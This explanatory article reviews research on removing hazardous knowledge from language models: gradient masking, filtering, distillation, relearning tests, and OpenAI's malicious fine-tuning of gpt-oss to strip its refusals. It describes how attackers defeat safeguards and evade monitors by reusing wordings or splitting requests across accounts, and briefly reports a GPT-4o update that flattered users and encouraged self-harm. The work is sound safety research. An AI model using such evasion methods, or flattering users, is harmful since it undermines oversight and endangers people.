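The same researchers measured how well the method tolerates missing labels, with Spanish as a proxy domain. They trained a model with 64 million weights on 1.2 billion tokens of simple children's stories in English and their Spanish translations. They reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 neurons in each block, and moved a growing share of the Spanish stories into the unlabeled group.

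Filtering quickly became less effective when it missed even a few Spanish stories. Masking lost effectiveness much more slowly. With 1 percent of the Spanish unlabeled, the model trained with masking ended up almost as bad at Spanish as one trained without any Spanish. But it was also worse at English, with a final error about equal to the filtered model's after 80 percent of its training.

To express how much Spanish got through, the researchers defined leakage:

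$$\text{leakage} = \frac{\text{Spanish tokens that give an ordinary model the same error}}{\text{unlabeled Spanish tokens in the masked model's training}}.$$

With a fifth of the Spanish unlabeled, the masked model was trained on 144 million unlabeled Spanish tokens but was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, a leakage of about 0.7 percent. A filter's leakage is 100 percent by definition, because the model learns normally from everything the filter misses.

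Low leakage greatly lowers the recall that the redundancy argument requires. With 2 percent leakage, each missed document counts a fiftieth as much. If any 50 of 10,000 documents can teach an ability, the recall needed would then fall from 99.5 percent to just above 75 percent.

That calculation assumes that other subjects leak as little as Spanish does, which is doubtful. Spanish stories contain many words that never appear in English ones, so a network can easily tell the two apart, whereas a dangerous virology paper shares most of its vocabulary with a harmless one. The leakage figures may also be too low. Deleting weights can make the model assign extremely low probabilities to some Spanish words, which raises its error even if it still knows a good deal of Spanish. The researchers corrected for this in their main results but not in their leakage measurements.

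Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. This is encouraging, because larger models may need fewer missed documents to learn a skill. But leading commercial models are thousands of times larger than the largest one tested, so the trend is weak evidence about leakage at that scale.

### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

In a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million weights on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7 percent of the text. Wikipedia's own classifier supplied the labels. It assigns topics to whole articles, so an article filed under medicine or chemistry can contain biology without a biology label.

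The experiment compared masking with two data filters. The weak filter left out only the biology articles, while the strict one also left out medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. The table shows how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict each kind of text as well as the masked and filtered models do, as a percentage of what the unfiltered model used.

| Method | Biology | Related fields | General knowledge |
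|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 4–5 | 93 | 110 |
| Strict filter | 4–5 | 33 | 115 |
| Selective gradient masking | 1 | 62 | 95 |

The masked model was worse at biology than either filtered model, although it was trained on every biology article. It retained much more knowledge of related fields than the strictly filtered model but much less than the weakly filtered one, so the reserved weights probably absorbed a good deal of medicine and chemistry too. The filtered models scored above 100 on general knowledge because the researchers replaced the missing articles with more training on the rest.

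Masking did little harm to general knowledge. The paper's main estimate is that masking slows training by 6 percent, while the analysis behind the table gives 5 percent. Results were similar when the researchers removed articles about the military and warfare instead of biology.

They then ran a relearning test, training each model on equal amounts of biology and other text until it predicted biology text as well as the unfiltered model. The model unlearned with RMU needed 13 million biology tokens, the weakly filtered model 85 million, and the strictly filtered and masked models 92 million each. The original training data contained about 137 million biology tokens, so the masked model needed about two thirds of that amount to catch up.

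Some of this resistance could have come from the masked model's slightly weaker general ability. To check, the researchers repeated the test with filtered models they stopped training early, when their general knowledge was no better than the masked model's. In this comparison, the masked model took about as long to recover as the weakly filtered one. The masked model improved faster at first, which suggests that masking had removed some of the biology knowledge only superficially.

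A developer might also want to keep the reserved weights for trusted users, such as medical researchers, and delete them for everyone else. The standard settings work badly for this because so few weights can learn from labeled biology. Before deletion, the model predicted biology only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 15 percent of the computation. With more reserved neurons and looser masking, the figure was 70 percent before deletion and 12 percent after. The developer therefore has to trade the quality of the full model against the thoroughness of the removal.

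### Tests on larger models

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) tested a related design on models with up to 5 billion weights. Each model had a small removable module for each of four fields: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for a specialized codebase. Text from a field always trains that field's module, and in the main experiment it also trained the shared weights half the time. This design separates knowledge during training, as do the natively unlearnable models that Ghosal and colleagues built, but it separates a few broad fields rather than single articles.

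With complete labels, a model with 800 million weights performed about as well as separately filtered models. One training run produced five versions, one with none of the four fields and four with one field each, using a fifth of the computation that filtering needed. Training a model without the four fields and then teaching each field to a small add-on was simpler and worked equally well. But performance generally dropped when the researchers switched on several add-ons together, while the modules did not have this problem.

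The modules had a clearer advantage when the researchers withheld half the labels. Without the relevant modules, the model predicted text from the removed fields as well as an ordinary model 60 percent of the way through training. The figure was 85 percent for both filtering and the add-ons. Roland and colleagues attribute the difference to absorption but have not tested this directly. Sixty percent is also far from complete removal, even though part of it reflects general language ability that helps with any text.

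In the experiments with models of up to 5 billion weights, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models kept widening on the removed fields, and the modular models followed the filtered ones closely. Every label was correct, so these experiments don't show whether absorption improves with size. The researchers always kept virology and removed the other three fields in these runs, and they trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes. Their relearning test used only about half a million tokens, so a more determined attacker would probably recover more of the removed knowledge.

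*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) removes behavior instead of knowledge, in models with up to 8 billion weights. The models are trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at a task. When an unintended behavior is detected in an attempt, only a removable add-on learns from that attempt.

### Copying behavior without the knowledge behind it

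Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the predictions of another, the teacher. For each token, the student minimizes

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_T \,\|\, p_S) = \sum_v p_T(v)\,\log\frac{p_T(v)}{p_S(v)},$$

where $p_T(v)$ and $p_S(v)$ are the probabilities that teacher and student give to token $v$. The sum is zero when the two models agree exactly. Companies already use distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of their models.

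Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, first used distillation to test whether a model that behaves as if it has forgotten something has actually forgotten it. They trained one model with 100 million weights on equal amounts of English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's predictions in both languages until the two behaved almost identically. When they trained both on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster. A model that started from random weights and copied the same predictions learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model.

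The result matters for the retraining standard because researchers often check only whether an unlearned model behaves like a retrained one. The bilingual model would have passed that check while keeping much of its Korean. The student that started from random weights had no Korean to begin with and could learn only what the predictions contained.

A developer who wants to remove a capability usually lacks a model that never learned it, so Lee and colleagues used unlearned models as teachers. They tried three unlearning methods: RMU, gradient ascent with ordinary training on a retain set, and MaxEnt, which trains a model to spread its predictions evenly over all tokens when it reads unwanted text. In the language experiment, these methods needed labels for less than 0.01 percent of the pretraining data. They also ran an arithmetic experiment, removing multiplication and division while keeping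 addition and subtraction.

In both experiments, the students relearned the unwanted skill much more slowly than their teachers, and some relearned it almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The result depended on the teacher. On arithmetic problems the teacher was supposed to remain able to solve, it scored 62 percent after RMU and 80 percent after MaxEnt. On those it was supposed to become unable to solve, it scored 6.8 percent after RMU and 1.3 percent after MaxEnt. RMU's student was also easier to retrain, probably because its teacher's outputs still reflected some of the unwanted skill.

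### Reducing the cost

Training a student from random weights is expensive. Lee and colleagues therefore developed UNDO, in which the student starts as a damaged copy of the teacher:

$$\theta_{\text{student}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{teacher}} + \alpha\beta N.$$

Here $N$ is random noise, $\alpha$ sets how much of the teacher to erase and $\beta$ sets the strength of the noise. If a teacher's weight is 0.5 and the noise is 0.3, then $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$ give the student a starting weight of $0.2 + 0.018 = 0.218$. Distillation then repairs the student until it is nearly as good as the teacher on the material it should keep. More damage makes the student harder to retrain but takes longer to repair.

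They measured robustness on a scale from the unlearned teacher to a model trained on filtered data:

$$\text{robustness} = \frac{P_{\text{UNDO}} - P_{\text{unlearned}}}{P_{\text{filtered}} - P_{\text{unlearned}}},$$

where $P$ is performance on the unwanted material after relearning. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched filtering with 60 to 80 percent of the computation. Reaching about half that robustness still took around 30 percent.

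The results for hazardous knowledge were less impressive. UNDO slowed the relearning of WMDP's biology and cybersecurity material by Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion weights, in tests with seven kinds of attack. But the model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, was 4.88 percent lower, and some other methods offered a similar balance between removal and general ability. The researchers suspect they used too little distillation, since they distilled on only 0.015 percent as much text as the model's original training used, compared with 20 to 35 percent in the other experiments. That is plausible, but nobody has yet shown that more distillation would bring these results up to the level of the others.

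*Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) describes a different arrangement, in which the teacher is one of the filtered models from *Deep Ignorance* and the student is Zephyr-7B. Zephyr already has the hazardous knowledge, just as the bilingual model already had knowledge of Korean, so there is reason to expect it to keep some of that knowledge after copying the teacher. The relearning test uses school mathematics problems. Training on these can expose poorly hidden knowledge, but it is a much weaker attack than training on biology papers.

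### Whether distillation amounts to filtering

In an online discussion of UNDO, a safety researcher argued that distilling an unlearned model differs little from filtering. A model unlearned with RMU behaves roughly like an ordinary model that produces noise whenever it recognizes a hazardous topic. A developer could use the same few labels to train a classifier, then distill the original model while skipping whatever the classifier flags.

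The method's developers replied that an original model's outputs can reveal unwanted knowledge even on harmless text. Suppose a company has a secret data center in one city and a public one in another. A filter removes every sentence that mentions the secret one. In a remaining sentence about the public data center, an original model that was trained on text about both will give a high probability to both cities. The new model copies those probabilities and learns the secret. Filtering had failed in this way in the developers' preliminary experiment with children's stories, where wanted and unwanted text were similar, though it worked for English and Korean.

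The critic doubted that RMU would prevent this, because it may leave a teacher's predictions on harmless text almost unchanged. The developers expected small but important differences but had not tested for them. Their example shows that skipping hazardous text is not always enough, but it doesn't show that an unlearned teacher leaks less.

The critic also found UNDO too expensive, and had hoped for nearly complete robustness at about 1 percent of the cost of pretraining. The developers answered that no such trade-off had existed before, and that a company that already distills its models would pay little extra to apply unlearning first. The critic agreed that a cheap, partial run could be useful for showing whether an expensive full distillation is likely to work.

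### Abilities that the remaining knowledge supports

Gradient masking and distillation help when a developer cannot label all the unwanted text, but they don't prevent a model from rebuilding an ability from knowledge it is supposed to keep. Through absorption, the weights set aside for removal also learn from unlabeled text that resembles the labeled examples. But a general chemistry textbook or a programming course belongs in the ordinary weights, because legitimate users need that knowledge. A distilled student likewise learns whatever its teacher's predictions on such texts reveal. Shilov and colleagues also expect their masked models, like models trained on filtered data, to use hazardous information that a user puts in the prompt.

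A model that can add can in principle work out $6 \times 7$ by adding seven six times, without any training on multiplication. In the hardest relearning test of the distillation experiments, even the model that had never trained on multiplication or division reached about 50 percent accuracy after about 2 million tokens. This test included direct training on both operations, but the model's knowledge of addition and subtraction may have helped it learn them quickly. A developer could remove addition as well, but the model would then be useless for most arithmetic.

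## What developers do and what capability removal can be relied on for

Outsiders know little about how leading developers keep hazardous knowledge out of their models. OpenAI has confirmed that it filters some pretraining data, and Anthropic has published an experiment with filtering. Both efforts concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For cybersecurity, Anthropic has instead limited who can use its models' most dangerous abilities.

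### Which developers filter their training data

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company filtered harmful content out of the pretraining data for these two open-weight models, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". It reused filters it had built for GPT-4o, a proprietary model.

Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have the resources for this kind of work but keep the details of pretraining secret because of competition and copyright risks. Her co-author Kyle O'Brien wrote online that he had not seen much about data filtering from developers of open models either. Some of them may filter without announcing it.

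Anthropic's published results come from pairs of medium-sized models that Chen and colleagues trained with and without a filter. They chose filtering because they thought it was hard to eliminate harmful content with post-hoc unlearning without impairing other abilities. They did not say whether any released Claude model used the filter.

Their experiment also shows that a filter's accuracy can mislead. They tested classifiers on labeled documents, using a score that combines recall and precision and has a maximum of 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted to flag weapons content, scored 0.96, and a much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94. Yet a model trained on data filtered by both in a two-step process did slightly better on hazardous questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that the test documents, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written in answer to exam questions, differed too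 much from real training text. A developer who reports only a filter's accuracy therefore hasn't shown that the filter prevents a model from learning hazardous information.

OpenAI does not seem to have relied on post-hoc unlearning for gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe its safeguards as filtering data, reducing the amount of biology data, and training it to refuse harmful requests. Other developers may use unlearning without disclosing it.

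### Worst-case fine-tuning of gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous an attacker could make gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models. They assumed a skilled attacker who could spend at least a million dollars on computation but could not train a comparable model from scratch. They then attacked the model themselves, using a method they call malicious fine-tuning.

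OpenAI's researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. For biology, they also trained it to use a web browser, to answer questions from several datasets, including WMDP, and to find errors that o3, another OpenAI model, had inserted into laboratory protocols.

The attack substantially raised the model's scores on many biology tests. On long-answer questions about creating biological threats, the original model scored about zero because it refused to answer, while the attacked model scored above the expert baseline. The attacked model still did worse than experts at finding errors in protocols. It scored below o3 overall on OpenAI's tests and about as well as o3 on tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, at which a model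 would meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. Existing open-weight models came close to gpt-oss on most tests, and these findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

The attack does not show whether the data filter helped, because the researchers did not repeat it on an unfiltered copy of gpt-oss. Their closest comparison was with o4-mini, a proprietary model with similar scores on general tests. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets roughly in half for gpt-oss but not for o4-mini, so the researchers expected o4-mini to do better in biology. After they trained both models to stop refusing, the two performed about equally well.

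Redundancy would explain this result. If any 250 of 10,000 documents can teach an ability, a developer who removes half of them leaves 20 times as many as the model needs. This comparison led Casper and colleagues to call the gpt-oss filter ineffective. It is better evidence that halving the data on a field is not enough than that the filter was ineffective, because it did not isolate the weapons filter and the two models may have differed in other ways.

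Wallace and colleagues see a possible benefit in the result, because an attacker who trained gpt-oss on more biology data might gain little from it. But they acknowledge that putting the filtered documents back, which they did not test, might make the model more dangerous than their attack did.

### Where cyber abilities come from

The researchers had much less success in cybersecurity. They trained gpt-oss on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which players exploit security flaws to find hidden text. The model's score on professional-level challenges rose only slightly, within the margin of error. In simulated computer networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 succeeded without hints.

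The model failed mostly because it managed its time badly, misused its tools and gave up on promising approaches too soon, problems that had little to do with security. At this level, it seems to have needed to improve its general skills more than its knowledge of hacking. But the training set was small and contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software.

Britain's AI Security Institute reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when testers told it to and gave it access. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the model gained its skills from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behavior, without being trained on security-related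 tasks.

How a model acquired a hazardous ability determines what a developer would have to remove. If the model learned to attack computers from a collection of hacking exercises, the developer could leave that collection out of the training data. If it learned mainly by becoming a better programmer, the forget set would have to include much of the training data that makes the model useful.

The account of Mythos Preview describes what Anthropic trained the model to do, but it doesn't test what caused the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The pretraining data presumably contained plenty of security manuals and vulnerability reports. Better reasoning may have helped the model use that knowledge, in which case a model trained without such text might be a much weaker attacker. To find out, a developer would have to train the same model again without the security text and compare the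 two. The gpt-oss results don't answer the question either, because the researchers changed only the last stage of training.

### Why neither removal nor suppression is a guarantee

Policymakers have shown interest in removing dangerous capabilities. Bogen and colleagues quote an international scientific report, prepared for the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, that lists unlearning as a way to remove capabilities that could help people make biological weapons or attack computers. Bogen and colleagues object that "unlearning" covers two different goals: removing the influence of chosen training data, and suppressing unwanted outputs, either by changing the trained model or by placing filters around it.

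Removal does not guarantee that a model will never output the information. A model trained without a certain phone number may still produce it, because it has learned how phone numbers work. If a developer removes a person's records but keeps those of similar people, the model may still correctly infer the person's illness when a user enters their age and address.

Suppression leaves the information in the model, so it would probably not satisfy a law requiring a company to remove particular training data. Suppression can also require the company to keep the information, because a filter that blocks pictures of Spider-Man has to recognize Spider-Man, and one that blocks statements about a person may need that person's name.

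Neither approach controls what people do with harmless outputs. Bogen and colleagues imagine a user who already has a recipe for a toxic molecule and asks a model about one ordinary reaction in it. The same answer may be harmless when given to nearly anyone else, and the model has no access to what this user already knows.

They recommend that judges and regulators ask whether a company made reasonable efforts, without expecting perfect results. This standard is sensible for many copyright and privacy disputes, where a court can order a remedy if a method fails. It is less reassuring for biological weapons, because a company's good faith would not help the victims of an attack.

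### Four aims compared

A method that works well for one of these purposes may be nearly useless for another. In the table, a hosted model is one that people can use only through the developer's servers, usually through a programming interface (API).

| Aim | What counts as success | What fits best | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take down one work | The developer stops using the work, or the model stops producing close copies | Retraining for the first, output filters for the second | The model learns the same content from other copies |
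| Delete personal data | The developer stops using the person's data | Retraining for many requests at once, or a design that separates sources | The model infers the facts from other data |
| Limit hazardous knowledge in a hosted model | Users cannot get substantial help with causing harm | Filters, monitoring and access limits, with removal as an extra layer | Users get around the filters |
| Release open weights safely | Making the model dangerous costs more than attackers can afford | Data filtering before training, followed by attacks like the one on gpt-oss | Attackers supply the missing knowledge |

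A takedown request may concern the training data, the outputs or both. Retraining settles only the issue of training data, as the generated picture of Mickey Mouse showed. An output filter may block too much, because American copyright law permits some parodies and courts struggle to say which. A company might retrain without an artist's work and argue that the work did not cause the similar pictures, because the new model still produces them. Bogen and colleagues reject this argument because the remaining data may include copies of the work or pictures based on it.

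Barez and colleagues consider privacy the most viable use of unlearning, but someone still has to decide whether a request to remove a person's photographs covers family pictures with that person in the background. Time is also a problem. California's privacy law gives companies 45 days to answer a deletion request, with a possible extension. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 processors, so retraining it in 45 days would take about 1,950 of them running without a break. A developer can reduce the processor time per request by handling many requests in one run.

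Suppression may be enough for some privacy claims. In 2019, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that Google should hide certain search results from users in Europe but did not necessarily have to delete the underlying data.

Hazardous knowledge in a model's weights matters less when the model is hosted, as long as users can't get at it. The developer can watch for misuse, close accounts and repair weaknesses as they appear. This advantage shrinks if the developer lets customers fine-tune the model, because they could undo its safeguards, as researchers have done through hosted fine-tuning services.

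None of that works once the weights are public, since anyone who runs the model can delete the filters around it. O'Brien and colleagues therefore consider suppression plausible only when the developer controls access. A release is also permanent. Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have withdrawn gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. Casper and colleagues expect enough fine-tuning to defeat any safeguard, so a developer can at best make that fine-tuning sufficiently burdensome.

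### Tools, monitoring and access

A model can look up facts it never learned. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the model no longer refusing requests and having a web browser. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models also answered hazardous questions when the prompt included the relevant abstracts. Removing facts from a model's weights may therefore achieve little if the model can search for them online.

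Browsing hardly helped with hacking. Even after training with the browser, gpt-oss did not try to use it in 74 percent of attempts, and it found something useful in only 4 percent. This fits the idea that search makes up for missing facts more easily than missing skills. But the researchers had blocked every site they could find that had solutions to the challenges, and a real attacker would not have that restriction.

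Access limits can treat users differently, which removal cannot do. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Mythos Preview's ability to turn software flaws into complete attacks was one of Anthropic's main reasons for not releasing it generally. The company instead offered it through Project Glasswing, a program for organizations that find and fix flaws in important software. According to *Section 3*, an unofficial digest of the model's system card, Anthropic sorts security requests by risk. It does not block requests from these trusted defenders, but in future general releases it plans to block prohibited uses and most high-risk ones, such as developing exploits.

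Anthropic used a related method for Claude Fable 5, which it released more widely. In its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (2026), Anthropic reports that classifiers detect security requests and pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on security tests. Anthropic calls these safeguards extremely difficult, though not impossible, to break. Anyone who breaks them presumably gets Fable 5's full abilities, because the classifiers do not change its weights.

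Partial removal can make monitoring more effective. Suppose a monitor has a 20 percent chance of detecting each hazardous request. An attacker who needs five answers has about a 33 percent chance of avoiding detection. If removal makes the model less helpful and the attacker needs 30 answers instead, that chance falls to about 0.1 percent. This calculation assumes that the monitor's failures are independent, which is optimistic. An attacker who finds one wording that gets past the monitor can reuse it, or split a project into innocent-looking questions and ask them from several accounts.

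### A useful layer or a false assurance

The best argument for removal is that it protects against the easiest attack, which is fine-tuning a model to disable its safeguards. People have done this to thousands of open-weight models, but it does not supply facts a model never learned. A determined group could find text containing those facts and train the model on it, but many casual users would not.

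How long capability removal delays misuse depends on what other developers release. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models are only 6 to 12 months behind the best proprietary ones. If one company filters its open model and another releases an equally capable model without filtering, an attacker can use the second. Comparing each new release with models already available can also make it look safer than it is. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of models, each only slightly more dangerous than the last, could eventually reach a high level of risk without any single release standing out.

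Critics worry that removal will lead people to rely on it too much. Bogen and colleagues warn policymakers against expecting a model that can do "everything but X". They compare generative models to personal computers, which nobody can make incapable of harm without also making them much less useful. A regulator who took a low WMDP score as proof of safety might accept weaker monitoring, which could leave the public less safe than if the developer had removed nothing. The worry is about what people might conclude from removal, so a developer can partly address it by publishing the results of relearning tests and attacks with search tools.

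The loss of defensive knowledge is harder to avoid. Project Glasswing exists because the skills that make Mythos Preview dangerous also help companies repair their software before similar models become widely available. Anthropic committed $100 million in credits for participants to use the model. If Anthropic had successfully removed those skills from the model, defenders would have lost them, and attackers might still have obtained them later from another developer's model.

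This objection is weaker where few legitimate users need the knowledge, as in advanced virology. A developer could give vetted researchers a separate, unfiltered model, but it would have to pay for both models and protect the unfiltered one from theft.
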